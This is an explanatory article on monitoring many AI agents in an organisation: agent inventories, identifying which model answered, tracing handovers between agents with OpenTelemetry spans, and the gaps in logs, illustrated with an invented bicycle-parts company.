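# Monitoring many AI agents at work: models, token use, scheduled jobs and conflicts over shared tasks

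## What has to be tracked when many agents work at once?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and taking them through tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web search, a customer database or an email account. Many organisations now run several agents at once, often from different suppliers. Staff start some by hand and schedule others. Two or more agents working for one organisation at the same time are a multi-agent deployment, even if nobody designed them to work together.

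Monitoring many agents at once means tracking which agents exist, what they are doing, what they cost and where they interfere with one another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

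### How an agent works

People have used the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. A programmer fixes the order of a workflow's steps in code, whereas in an agent the model picks the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), applies a similar test, counting a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

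Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. One such call is a request.
3. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
4. If the model returned a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and goes back to step 2.

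A run is one execution of an agent, from start to stop. If a person takes part, it is called a session. A run can contain hundreds of tool calls, and nobody sets the number in advance.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Each request carries the whole prompt so far, so later requests in a run are bigger than early ones. Suppose the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. By the 50th request the prompt is 59,000 tokens long, but the 50 requests together have used about 1.7 million input tokens. Doubling the run to 100 requests more than triples the total, to nearly 6 million. Suppliers reduce the cost with prompt caching, which reuses text the model has already processed and is charged at a lower rate than fresh input.

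Each request can also hold only a limited number of tokens, called the context window. Bolin explains that when a Codex run gets close to this limit, the harness replaces the earlier material with a shorter version. The prompt is then no longer a full record of the run, so anyone who wants one has to keep it somewhere else.

A scheduled job is a run started by a clock or an event rather than a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users schedule work in three places: Anthropic's cloud, a desktop app on the user's machine, and an open session on that machine. So even one employee using one product can have upcoming jobs in three places.

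### Three kinds of deployment

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises users to choose among the options it describes partly by asking who coordinates the work. The same question is useful for sorting deployments for monitoring, because whoever coordinates the work usually holds the record of it.

In the simplest arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, hands each part to a sub-agent and collects the results. Everything the sub-agents do traces back to one run and one instruction.

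Several agents can also work as peers from a shared task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental version of this, which is off by default. A lead session creates the tasks, and the others take unassigned ones, mark them in progress or completed, and message each other. The list shows which session has which task, but it is stored in files on the user's computer that Claude Code never uploads, so colleagues on other computers cannot see it. When the feature is on, Claude can launch teammates without anyone asking for a team or confirming the launch, so the user may not know the team exists.

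The third kind has no coordinator. Different staff start unrelated agents that happen to touch the same files, accounts or tickets. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, call this kind of coding work "multi-agent by necessity", because the requests come from separate people and no single agent receives them all. They argue that if thousands of contributors sent their requests through one central planner, it would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

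Mediratta and colleagues built 155 pairs of coding tasks. In 85 pairs, the two tasks required incompatible edits to the same code, although a joint solution existed. One agent given both requests, using Claude Opus 4.8, satisfied both in 62% of those pairs. Two agents working in parallel, each with one request and no information about the other, did so in 16%. In the other 70 pairs, the two changes had to fit a shared interface, and the success rates were 86% for one agent and 57% for two. The parallel agents' changes generally passed their own tests but failed when combined. The researchers chose tasks that conflict, so the results measure how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts occur in ordinary work.

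No complete log forms by itself in this third kind. An orchestrator's run passes through one program, and a team's tasks sit in one list, but unrelated agents each leave records wherever their own harness puts them, which might be a laptop, a supplier's cloud or a helpdesk system. They share only the thing they are working on, such as a code repository or a customer account, which records the changes made to it but not the work behind them. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, points out that in software projects an abandoned duplicate never becomes a pull request (a proposed set of changes submitted for review), and that when two agents race to finish one task, only the winner leaves a trace. Sarkar's measurements come from simulated agents and don't show how common this is, but the gap in the record follows from how repositories work.

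Most companies seem to have records split in this way. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 enterprises by the trade publication VentureBeat. In it, 85% used two or more platforms for running agents and 15% used one. The sample is small, but the margin is wide. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation that governs every agent has reach over the whole system and can demand the records. The difficulty in that case is practical, since someone still has to collect them.

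### A day at Oakmoor

Oakmoor is an invented company that sells bicycle parts online. It runs five agents, each on a different platform. Three belong to its engineers, Ruth, Tomasz and Deniz. The fourth writes a nightly sales report, and the fifth answers support tickets.

- 02:00. The report agent starts on a timer in a supplier's cloud. It reads the orders database, writes up the previous day's sales and emails the managers. The analyst who set it up left in the spring.
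- 09:15. Ruth hears that the website gives wrong delivery dates for orders placed on Fridays. She tells her coding agent to fix it, and the agent starts two sub-agents to search the code.
- 09:40. Tomasz opens a ticket that the support agent filed overnight, after eleven customers complained about delivery dates. It is the same fault. His agent gets to work on it.
- 10:20. Ruth submits her fix. Tomasz sees it and deletes his agent's version.
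- 11:00. Deniz has an agent change the delivery estimate from a single date to a range. The new code merges with Ruth's without any warning, since the two changes are on different lines, but Ruth's code still expects one date. Programmers call this a semantic conflict.
- 14:00. The order page now shows only the earliest date in the range. The support agent reads the page and promises that date to customers.
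- 17:30. Deniz's agent renames a column in the orders database. None of the engineers has heard of the nightly report.
- 02:00. The report agent looks for the column that held refunds, does not find it, uses a similar one and emails the managers a sales figure that is too high.

Nobody at Oakmoor was careless, and no agent crashed. What each person lacked was an answer to a fairly simple question.

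At 14:00 the support manager needs to know what is running. Something has changed the delivery dates, and it could have been any agent that worked on the website that day. Asking people in the office would identify three of these agents, but probably not the two sub-agents that Ruth never asked for.

The manager then has to find out what those agents did, and at the end of the month the finance team will want to know what it cost. The invoice lists Tomasz's abandoned attempt as a number of tokens. Nothing connects those tokens to the delivery-date fault or shows that Oakmoor paid for the same repair twice. At worst, the invoice is also the first sign of a runaway agent. About a fifth of the companies in Plumb's survey had no way to stop such an agent's spending in real time.

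At 17:30, Deniz needed to know which jobs were due to run that night and what data they read, but couldn't look this up. With that information, a two-minute conversation would have dealt with the renamed column. The schedule exists, but it is in the account of an analyst who no longer works there.

Tomasz also needed to know who was working on what before he started his agent at 09:40. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer from existing records. The logs of Ruth's agent and Tomasz's agent could both be complete and accurate without either containing any record of the other agent. Either a person or program has to compare the logs while the agents are still working, or the agents have to record a claim on a task before they begin it.

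### Why ordinary software monitoring is not enough

Companies have monitored software for decades, and the usual tools apply to agents too. These tools rely on telemetry, the data a running system sends out about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Signals*, from the open-source project behind a widely used telemetry standard, defines the main types. A log is a recording of an event, such as Ruth's agent editing a file at 09:52. A metric is a measurement taken while the software runs, such as the tokens the support agent uses each hour. A trace is the path of one request through a system. For Ruth's agent, it would link every step from her instruction to the finished fix.

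Ordinary monitoring mostly watches these for errors, delays and unusual volumes, but an agent can do the wrong thing without producing any of them. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks an agent to move a medical appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns success. In another example, an agent processes an expense claim through all the normal stages, but classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Oakmoor's second sales report is the same kind of fault, and the platform would list the run as completed.

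A wasteful run can look just as healthy. IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* describes an agent that makes 50 calls to outside services for a task that should need two or three, and all 50 may succeed. Redundancy is even harder to see because it involves more than one run. Tomasz's agent did its task well, but that task was already being handled.

When the company finds out about a mistake also matters. Wang and colleagues planted faults in 72 of 96 runs on tasks such as order processing, where every change to an order leaves a permanent entry in an audit record. With no intervention, 25% of the runs ended in the right state. Repair after the run raised that to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe actions stayed at 50%, because the repair could not undo earlier actions. Interrupting the agent mid-run raised the share free of unsafe actions to 87.5%. The faults were artificial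 and the test used a single model, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings, though the distinction between correctable and permanent mistakes will. Oakmoor can reissue a sales report, but the support agent's promises have already reached the customers.

An agent can also act differently each time it is given the same instruction, whereas conventional software usually behaves the same way on every run. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models repeatedly on 200 questions and found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten identical runs. The agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions that produced one or two sequences, but only 41–65% of the time on those that produced four or more.

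Those agents could only search for information. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested work closer to an office job, with 1,140 runs of 19 tasks on simulated tools such as email, calendars and contacts. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity between runs of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The inputs they gave those tools, such as search terms, dates and message text, varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. Vague requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered that to 0.52. The six models, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, are all old by now, so newer ones may be more consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on real business software, still found large differences between runs. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

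Monitoring therefore needs a record of each run as well as a copy of the agent's instructions, since the report agent's instructions were the same on both nights. Yagubyan suggests a simple check: compare the first two tool calls of a run with those of a known good one, since 60% of the divergences began there. Runs that kept to the usual tools also succeeded more often, while differences in the inputs to those tools did not predict failure. The check would probably not have flagged Oakmoor's report, because the agent still queried the database and then sent the email, as usual, and only a column name in the query was different.

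## How does an organisation find out which agents and models it is running?

At Oakmoor, the support manager had nowhere to look up which agents had worked on the website that day. It would have helped to have an agent inventory, which is a maintained list of an organisation's agents with the owner, model, permissions and status of each. A company with five agents could write one in an afternoon, but it would go out of date as soon as somebody set up another agent.

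### What goes into an entry

A good entry lets someone who has never heard of the agent work out what it does, what it can reach and whom to call about it. Oakmoor's entry for its nightly report agent might look like this, once someone had found the agent and agreed to take it over:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-0004 |
| Owner | Head of sales; if that post is empty, the finance director |
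| Purpose | Email the managers the previous day's sales, minus refunds |
| Platform | Supplier's cloud, in the former analyst's account |
| Model and version | The supplier's "latest" model; exact version in the request log |
| Credentials | Read-only database password; key to the reports mailbox |
| Tools and data | Database query (orders table, including the refunds column); email |
| Triggers | Timer, 02:00 every day |
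| Budget | $30 a month |
| Last run | Today, 02:00, completed |
| Retirement date | 31 December, unless the owner renews it |

People have to supply the owner, purpose, budget and retirement date. Software can fill in most of the rest, including fields such as "last run" that change too often to update by hand. The identifier connects the entry to the agent's logs, credentials and bills. It has to stay the same if the agent is renamed, and no other agent should reuse it.

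Detail matters most under "Tools and data". If the entry had listed the refunds column, Deniz could have searched for it and gone straight to the report agent, whereas an entry that said only "orders database" would have helped little.

The retirement date is needed because a scheduled agent keeps running after its owner leaves or loses interest. Few organisations seem to plan for this. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, cites a survey in which 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that agents no longer needed were fully retired. Simko wrote for Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents.

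An organisation also has to decide what counts as one agent. In another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The Alliance took the answers as a sign of confusion about what an autonomous agent is. A workable rule is one entry for each combination of instructions, credentials and owner. Ruth's two sub-agents existed only for part of one run, so they belong in that run's log, next to the identifier of the agent that started them. If her agent had set up a job that continued after the run, that job would need its own entry.

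### Where to look, and what each method misses

The obvious method is to ask people to register their agents, and it is the only one that reliably identifies each agent's owner and purpose. It fails when people forget or don't think of what they have made as an agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), an unregistered agent may start as a plugin, a setting switched on in existing software or a quick internal script. At Oakmoor, the only person who could have registered the report agent had already left.

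Administrators can also check the list each platform keeps of the agents built on it. This needs no cooperation from staff, but each list covers only one platform, and Plumb reports that the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents. Even one supplier's list can be incomplete. Google Cloud's *Register agents* says that automatic registration normally covers only supported agents in the one project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources) where the company has switched the registry on. Administrators can extend automatic registration to other projects with a management boundary setting, but they have to manually register agents that run on the company's own servers or in another supplier's cloud.

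Credentials are a more general clue, because any agent needs a password, key or access token to read a private database or send company email, whoever built it and wherever it runs. A list of the credentials a company has issued therefore shows where agents might be. But many agents use a person's credentials. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, describes a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries, in which 53% said their organisation logs agent activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. Such records don't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

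A gateway is a server that sits between a company's agents and its model suppliers and passes on the agents' requests. Since an agent sends a request for nearly every step, a gateway can detect agents that nobody registered and record how active each one is. It misses any requests that don't pass through it. If the supplier of Oakmoor's support agent calls the model from its own cloud, those requests never cross Oakmoor's network. An engineer with a separate key can also call the model supplier directly, and a model that runs on a laptop needs no outside connection. A company can close some of these gaps by keeping the suppliers' keys only on the gateway and blocking direct connections to the suppliers from its network.

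Invoices and expense claims will reveal supplier-hosted products, including ones that bypass the gateway. But they arrive weeks late and usually list an account rather than an agent. They also leave out free services and agents bundled with software the company already pays for.

Finally, a company can scan laptops for agent programs, and code repositories for the instruction files, keys and scheduled scripts that agents use. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its device-management tools would find agents on Windows machines. The tools would first detect OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and later others such as Claude Code. A scan can show that a program is installed, but not what the employee uses it for, and it misses computers the company does not manage.

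Nearly all of these methods can miss agents on personal accounts. The employee pays the subscription, so the company receives no invoice, and the traffic goes to the same website as the company's own account. In a survey by the security company Netskope (2026), 88% of respondents could not tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones. The best remaining clue is the agent's access to company systems. For example, when an employee connects a personal agent to a company mailbox, the mail system issues an access token that an administrator can look for. If the employee only pastes company text into the agent, there may be nothing to find.

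Agents that other agents create are hard to track for a different reason. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, warned that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A harness can now log the sub-agents it launches. But an agent with command-line access can also start a separate agent program, which may use the same credentials. The organisation can then tell the two agents apart only if the new one has its own identifier and a record shows which agent started it.

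### Which model answered?

An inventory entry can name the model an agent is supposed to use, but the model it actually uses can change from one request to the next. Sometimes the name in the settings is an alias, such as "latest", which the supplier can point at a new version without the customer changing anything. Some companies use a router, software that picks a model for each request, perhaps a cheap one for easy questions. Many systems also have a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable.

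OpenClaw, for example, chooses a supplier for each request based on the user's settings, the suppliers available at that moment and a list of those each agent may use, according to a study of its source code in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026). Two requests in the same run could therefore go to companies with different prices and rules for handling data.

If Oakmoor's support agent starts giving worse answers, the first thing to check is whether its model changed. The inventory entry would not show this, because it would still list the same alias. The log of each request should therefore record the model the agent requested, the exact version named in the supplier's reply, and the supplier. An unexpected mismatch between the first two is worth an alert.

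Some platforms already do part of this. Google Cloud breaks down an agent's requests, errors and token use by model, but only for agents set up to send telemetry. However, the model version given in a reply is only the supplier's own account of what it ran. The supplier of a finished product, such as a support agent, may not disclose the model, in which case the accurate inventory entry is "unknown".

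### Giving each agent its own identity

Chan and colleagues made an early case for tracking agents, before most of these products existed. They were thinking of regulators and the public as well as companies. They proposed monitoring agents in real time and keeping two kinds of record.

An agent identifier is a mark attached to some of an agent's outputs, such as a line in each request it sends to another company's service. It might show only that an agent is involved, or it might identify a particular one. Chan and colleagues suggested linking the identifier to an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, including test results and past incidents; the particular agent, including its goal, tools, permissions and whether a person or another agent created it; and the people and companies responsible. If a bank customer reported a scam, for example, a regulator could use the identifier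 from the transaction to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs, in more detail where the risks are greater. Both the company that runs the agent and the services the agent uses could keep one. Chan and colleagues argued that some logs should outlast the agent, because harm can surface later and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. They also warned that people can run agents on their own hardware, outside any supplier's control, and that detailed records about an agent can amount to records about its user. They called for more research rather than immediate adoption.

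Suppliers have since built versions of these ideas for use inside a company. In April 2026 Google launched a platform that lets customers give every agent a unique cryptographic ID, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. By default, agents do not share these identities and no other program can impersonate them, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*. Google's logs record both the agent and the person when an agent acts for someone, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. These logs would distinguish Tomasz's actions from his agent's, but only two of Google's own services support the identities.

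Google's registry also works with an open standard in which an agent publishes an "Agent Card". The agent's makers write the card themselves, and developers and other agents use it to find out what the agent can do. The 2024 proposal uses the same name, but for a different purpose.

When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 in November 2025, the registry of agents was part of Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities. Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026, and the separate registry view in Entra was due to close after that date. Entra still issues identities, called Agent IDs, but its administrators now see only the agents that have one. Agent 365 has the fuller list, which any administrator with the right role can view without buying a licence. Microsoft has also released a preview feature that imports agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds.

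That list may have gaps too. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* says that some older blueprints, the templates for agent identities, may not appear until someone registers them. It also says Microsoft will keep supporting the existing registration interfaces. But Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, a customer notice, says the old interface will close and customers will have to register their agents again through a new one. Any company that registered agents early should check that those agents are still listed.

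No official standard yet covers all this, so a company that buys an identity system is buying one supplier's design. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project for NIST, the US standards agency, on how organisations should identify agents, check those identities and control what agents may do. Biometric Update describes the paper in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference session on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

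### One registry or many?

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 60% of organisations' agent registries were in a custom or standalone database, 42% in an identity system, 34% in an internal list of services and 17% on an outside agent platform. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some organisations must use more than one.

There is a decent case for letting each team keep its own records, because the people who run an agent know what it is for and will notice when its job changes. People tend to fill in a central form once and then forget it, and they will avoid registration if it holds up work.

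Still, team records would not have saved Oakmoor's sales report. Deniz works in engineering and the report belonged to sales, so even a complete engineering list would have left it out. Someone who has to cancel a stolen key at midnight also needs one place to look, without first working out which of twelve teams to wake.

The information is probably better split between a central registry and the individual teams. The registry would hold the fields that people outside the team need: identifier, owner, credentials, data, triggers and retirement date. Each team would keep its agents' instructions, tests and change history, linked from the registry entry. Every month, the central team could compare the registry with credentials, gateway logs and invoices, and either find an owner for anything that does not match or switch it off. At Oakmoor's size, a shared spreadsheet would be enough for the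 registry.

A gateway can give teams a reason to keep the central registry current. Google Cloud offers one that checks the registry before forwarding a request and cannot find an agent in another project until that agent is registered. But a missing entry can then block useful work, so somebody has to be available to fix it.

### How complete are real inventories?

In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% of organisations had a registry that updated in real time and 32% had one that did not. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The Alliance questioned 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, so the figures are more than a year old. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

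A more widely quoted figure comes from a January 2026 survey of 418 such professionals, 82% of whom said their organisation had discovered, in the past year, at least one agent or automated workflow that security or IT staff had not known about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced this under the headline that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The headline is broader than the finding, because some of the discoveries may not have been agents in the usual sense and all of them were known by the time of the survey. Token Security paid for this survey and helped write the questions.

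The Alliance contrasts the 82% with the 68% of respondents who reported high visibility of their agents, and concludes that many are overconfident. The two answers are compatible, though the Alliance may be right. A company that searches hard will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and will have better grounds for confidence.

Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they asked different questions. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* covers a survey of 750 business leaders for the software company AvePoint, in which 21% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 26% of 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies said they could not detect unauthorised agents. EY, which ran that survey, sells advice on AI governance. In the survey that Riley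 describes, 99% had found "ungoverned AI" in the past year, and only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. The term "ungoverned AI" could cover an employee's chatbot. Palo Alto Networks, which published those results, sells security software.

None of these figures measures how complete an inventory is, because that would require knowing how many agents there are. An organisation can roughly estimate the total with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a review of credentials finds 40 agents, the gateway logs show 30, and 20 are on both lists. The logs include half of the agents found in the credential review. If they also include half of all agents, the total is about 60, twice the number in the logs. The two lists together contain 50 agents, so about ten are missing. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. Agents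 on personal accounts are often missing from both lists, so the true number is probably higher.

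## What does a log of agent work contain, and how far can it explain a failure?

A detailed log usually shows what an agent did on a particular afternoon. It is much less help in working out why a job went wrong, especially when one agent handed part of the work to another.

### Spans and traces

A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model request or a tool call. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and a set of attributes, which are labelled details such as the model's name.

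Two further identifiers connect the spans. A span's parent identifier points to the span that started it, so a viewing program can draw the spans as a tree. All spans in one piece of work share a trace identifier. The program that starts the work generates this identifier, and every program that joins later must reuse it.

A program on another computer can't reuse the trace identifier unless the caller sends it. The standard way to send it is a line of text called `traceparent`. OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* gives this example:

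`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the version of the format. The long string is the trace identifier, the shorter one identifies the span that made the call, and the final 01 means the caller is recording this trace. The receiving program keeps the trace identifier, opens a new span for its own work and lists the caller's span as its parent.

### OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for agents

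It is hard to combine spans from two suppliers if one labels a number `tokens_in` and the other labels it `prompt_size`. The remedy is a set of agreed names, or semantic conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out the ones for agents built on generative AI. Each span states its operation, and four of these matter most here:

- `create_agent`: a program sets up a new agent, usually on a remote service. An inventory could pick up new agents from these spans.
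- `invoke_agent`: a person or program gives an agent something to do.
- `execute_tool`: an agent uses a tool.
- `chat`: the harness sends a request to a chat model.

The attributes fill in the details. The `invoke_agent` span of a coding agent might hold these:

| Attribute | Meaning | Example | Must the span include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Operation | invoke_agent | Yes |
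| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Model supplier | openai | Yes |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | Agent | coder | If available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model requested | coder-latest | If available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | coder-2026-11-03 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Tokens read | 34,600 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens written | 1,900 | Recommended |
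| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Text sent to the model | (the full prompt) | Only if the user opts in |

The last column matters when choosing a product, because a supplier can follow the conventions and still deliver spans with no token counts, no exact model version and none of the text. Even the name of the model's provider is a best guess, because several companies offer models through the same interface and some pass requests on to another company.

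According to the project's own documents, these conventions are not stable, though secondary reports disagree about this. In April 2026 every attribute specific to generative AI had the status "Development", and the only stable ones were general, such as the server's address and the type of error. In June the project moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). On 21 August the conventions still had Development status in the new repository, which had no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). A later version of OpenTelemetry's agent conventions adds a span for a whole workflow and separates remote agents from local ones, but it also has Development status.

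A company can use the names now, as long as it expects some of them to change. OpenTelemetry asks tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old names until the user opts in to the new ones. Two products that both follow OpenTelemetry can therefore label the same thing differently, so it helps to look at a few raw spans from each before building a report on them.

New agent frameworks may have no spans for a while, because someone has to write the code that produces them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this work as taking "substantial engineering time" per framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

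### A handover from planner to coder

Suppose Oakmoor later gives Ruth a planning agent, which turns tickets into instructions and hands them to a coding agent on another supplier's platform. The support manager files a ticket asking for the order page to show the whole range of delivery dates. The manager adds that the nightly file for the courier company must keep its single date. Ruth passes the ticket to the planner, and the two agents produce this trace:

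| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds from start | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent` planner | 0–94 | | |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | 0–3 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` read_ticket | 3–4 | | |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` | 4–13 | 4,700 | 600 |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool` send_to_coder | 13–88 | | |
| 6 | 5 | `invoke_agent` coder | 14–87 | | |
| 7 | 6 | `chat` | 14–20 | 8,600 | 200 |
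| 8 | 6 | `execute_tool` read_file | 20–21 | | |
| 9 | 6 | `chat` | 21–51 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 6 | `execute_tool` edit_and_test | 51–81 | | |
| 11 | 6 | `chat` | 81–87 | 14,000 | 200 |
| 12 | 1 | `chat` | 88–94 | 5,500 | 200 |

The planner reads the ticket and writes a 600-token plan in span 4. In span 5, it sends the plan to the coder and waits. The coder opens a file, writes a change, runs the tests and reports back. In span 12, the planner tells Ruth that the job is finished.

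The parent column shows who started what. Span 6 belongs to the coder, but its parent is the planner's tool call, so Ruth can follow the coder's work back to her own request. The coder took 73 of the 94 seconds, 42 on model requests and 31 on tools. It also used 34,600 of the 48,800 input tokens. The conventions allow span 6 to include the coder's token total as well. If it does, a program that adds up every span will count those tokens twice.

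The planner left the courier out of its plan. The coder then changed a function that both the order page and the courier's file depend on, and the tests passed because none of them covers the file. Every operation succeeded, but that night the courier's system rejected the file because it now contained two dates.

If the log includes the text, Ruth can find this in a few minutes by comparing the ticket in span 3 with the plan in span 4. Without the text, she can see only that twelve operations succeeded and that their timings were plausible.

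### When the trace identifier goes missing

Suppose the coder's platform ignores the `traceparent` line. Its harness starts a new trace, so spans 6 to 11 get a different trace identifier and span 6 has no parent. In the planner's trace, the coder's work appears only as one successful 75-second tool call. That trace includes 14,200 input tokens and omits the other 34,600. The coder's trace is complete in itself but doesn't show where the plan came from.

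Ruth could try to match the two traces by time. That works if the coding platform started only one run around then, but in a company that starts 40 runs a minute it would be guesswork, particularly if the two suppliers' clocks differ by a few seconds. A simple precaution is to put the ticket number on both traces. Another is to record a hash of each message between agents, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing tool that records this hash along with an identifier. Someone can then match the sender's record with the receiver's even if neither log contains the message.

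Gaps like this are fairly common in real products. Claude Code correctly places a sub-agent's spans under the tool call that launched it. But according to Anthropic, interactive sessions ignore any `traceparent` they find, in case it is a stray one from their environment, and only sessions started by a program join an existing trace. Claude Code also doesn't send the `traceparent` to other companies' model services.

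By default, it also leaves the line out when a company routes requests through its own gateway, because some gateways reject headers they don't recognise. So a company that installs a gateway to find its agents may break their traces until an administrator changes one setting.

Other tools have different gaps. LangChain, which makes software for building and tracing agents, can trace only the top-level events of sessions on Anthropic's hosted agent service, and doesn't yet fully trace sub-agents there. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* explains how an application can exchange trace identifiers with GitHub's coding agent, but describes this as an advanced feature that most users don't need, which is probably true of companies with only one agent.

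Suppliers are still adding basic monitoring features. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its developer platform, including its hosted agents, to customers' existing monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

Even perfect tracing would not have connected Deniz's change to the order page with the support agent's wrong promises, because a parent link records one agent handing work to another, and neither agent had done that. In a case like this, an investigator has to start from the page and look for every trace that involves it.

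### What the records leave out

In their November 2026 survey of 90 studies of agent logs, Wang and colleagues found that research tools generally record what happens inside one agent well, including its model requests, tool calls and timings, but record the links between agents less consistently. A log can describe both ends of a handover in detail and still lack the information that connects them.

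The survey also found that fewer tools record an agent's stated reasoning or the permissions it acted under. Software can observe inputs, outputs and timings directly, but it relies on the agent to expose its reasoning and on another system to supply the permissions. An ordinary trace probably wouldn't show Oakmoor why the coder was allowed to edit a function that the courier's file depended on.

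What a log captures also depends on where the logging software runs. Most of the tools run inside the agent's harness, where they can record which agent and step each event belongs to, but they miss anything that happens outside it. Others run outside the harness, at a gateway or in the operating system. These can record a command that the harness never logged, but someone then has to work out which agent ran it. Wang and colleagues found only a few tools that combine the two approaches.

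Default settings also limit what a log contains. In Claude Code, tracing is off until someone turns it on, and even then the spans omit the user's prompts and the details and results of tool calls. There is good reason to omit this text, which may include customers' data, but a company that wants it for an investigation has to choose to record it before the failure happens. Even with that recording on, Claude Code cuts long results at 60 KB by default. It also saves a tool's output only when the call returns normally, so if the tool raises an error, the span records the failure but not the output, which is often what an investigator wants most.

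Records can also disappear without anyone noticing. Anthropic explains that if the server collecting the telemetry is unreachable, an agent built with its development kit keeps running and drops the data, and by default it reports no error. The software sends traces in batches every five seconds, so if something kills the process, the last few seconds of data may be lost, and these are likely to be useful for explaining the failure. OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. One way to tell the two apart is to compare the traces with a second record, such as the gateway's count of requests.

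### Breaking a system on purpose

Seyedghorban and colleagues built their tool to cause failures as well as record them, so developers can test whether a log explains a failure without waiting for one to occur. A developer marks the main points in an existing system, such as model requests, tool calls and messages between agents. The developer runs a task normally, then switches on a fault at one of those points and runs the task again. The tool records the fault on the ordinary span for that operation, so the two traces have the same form and are easy to compare.

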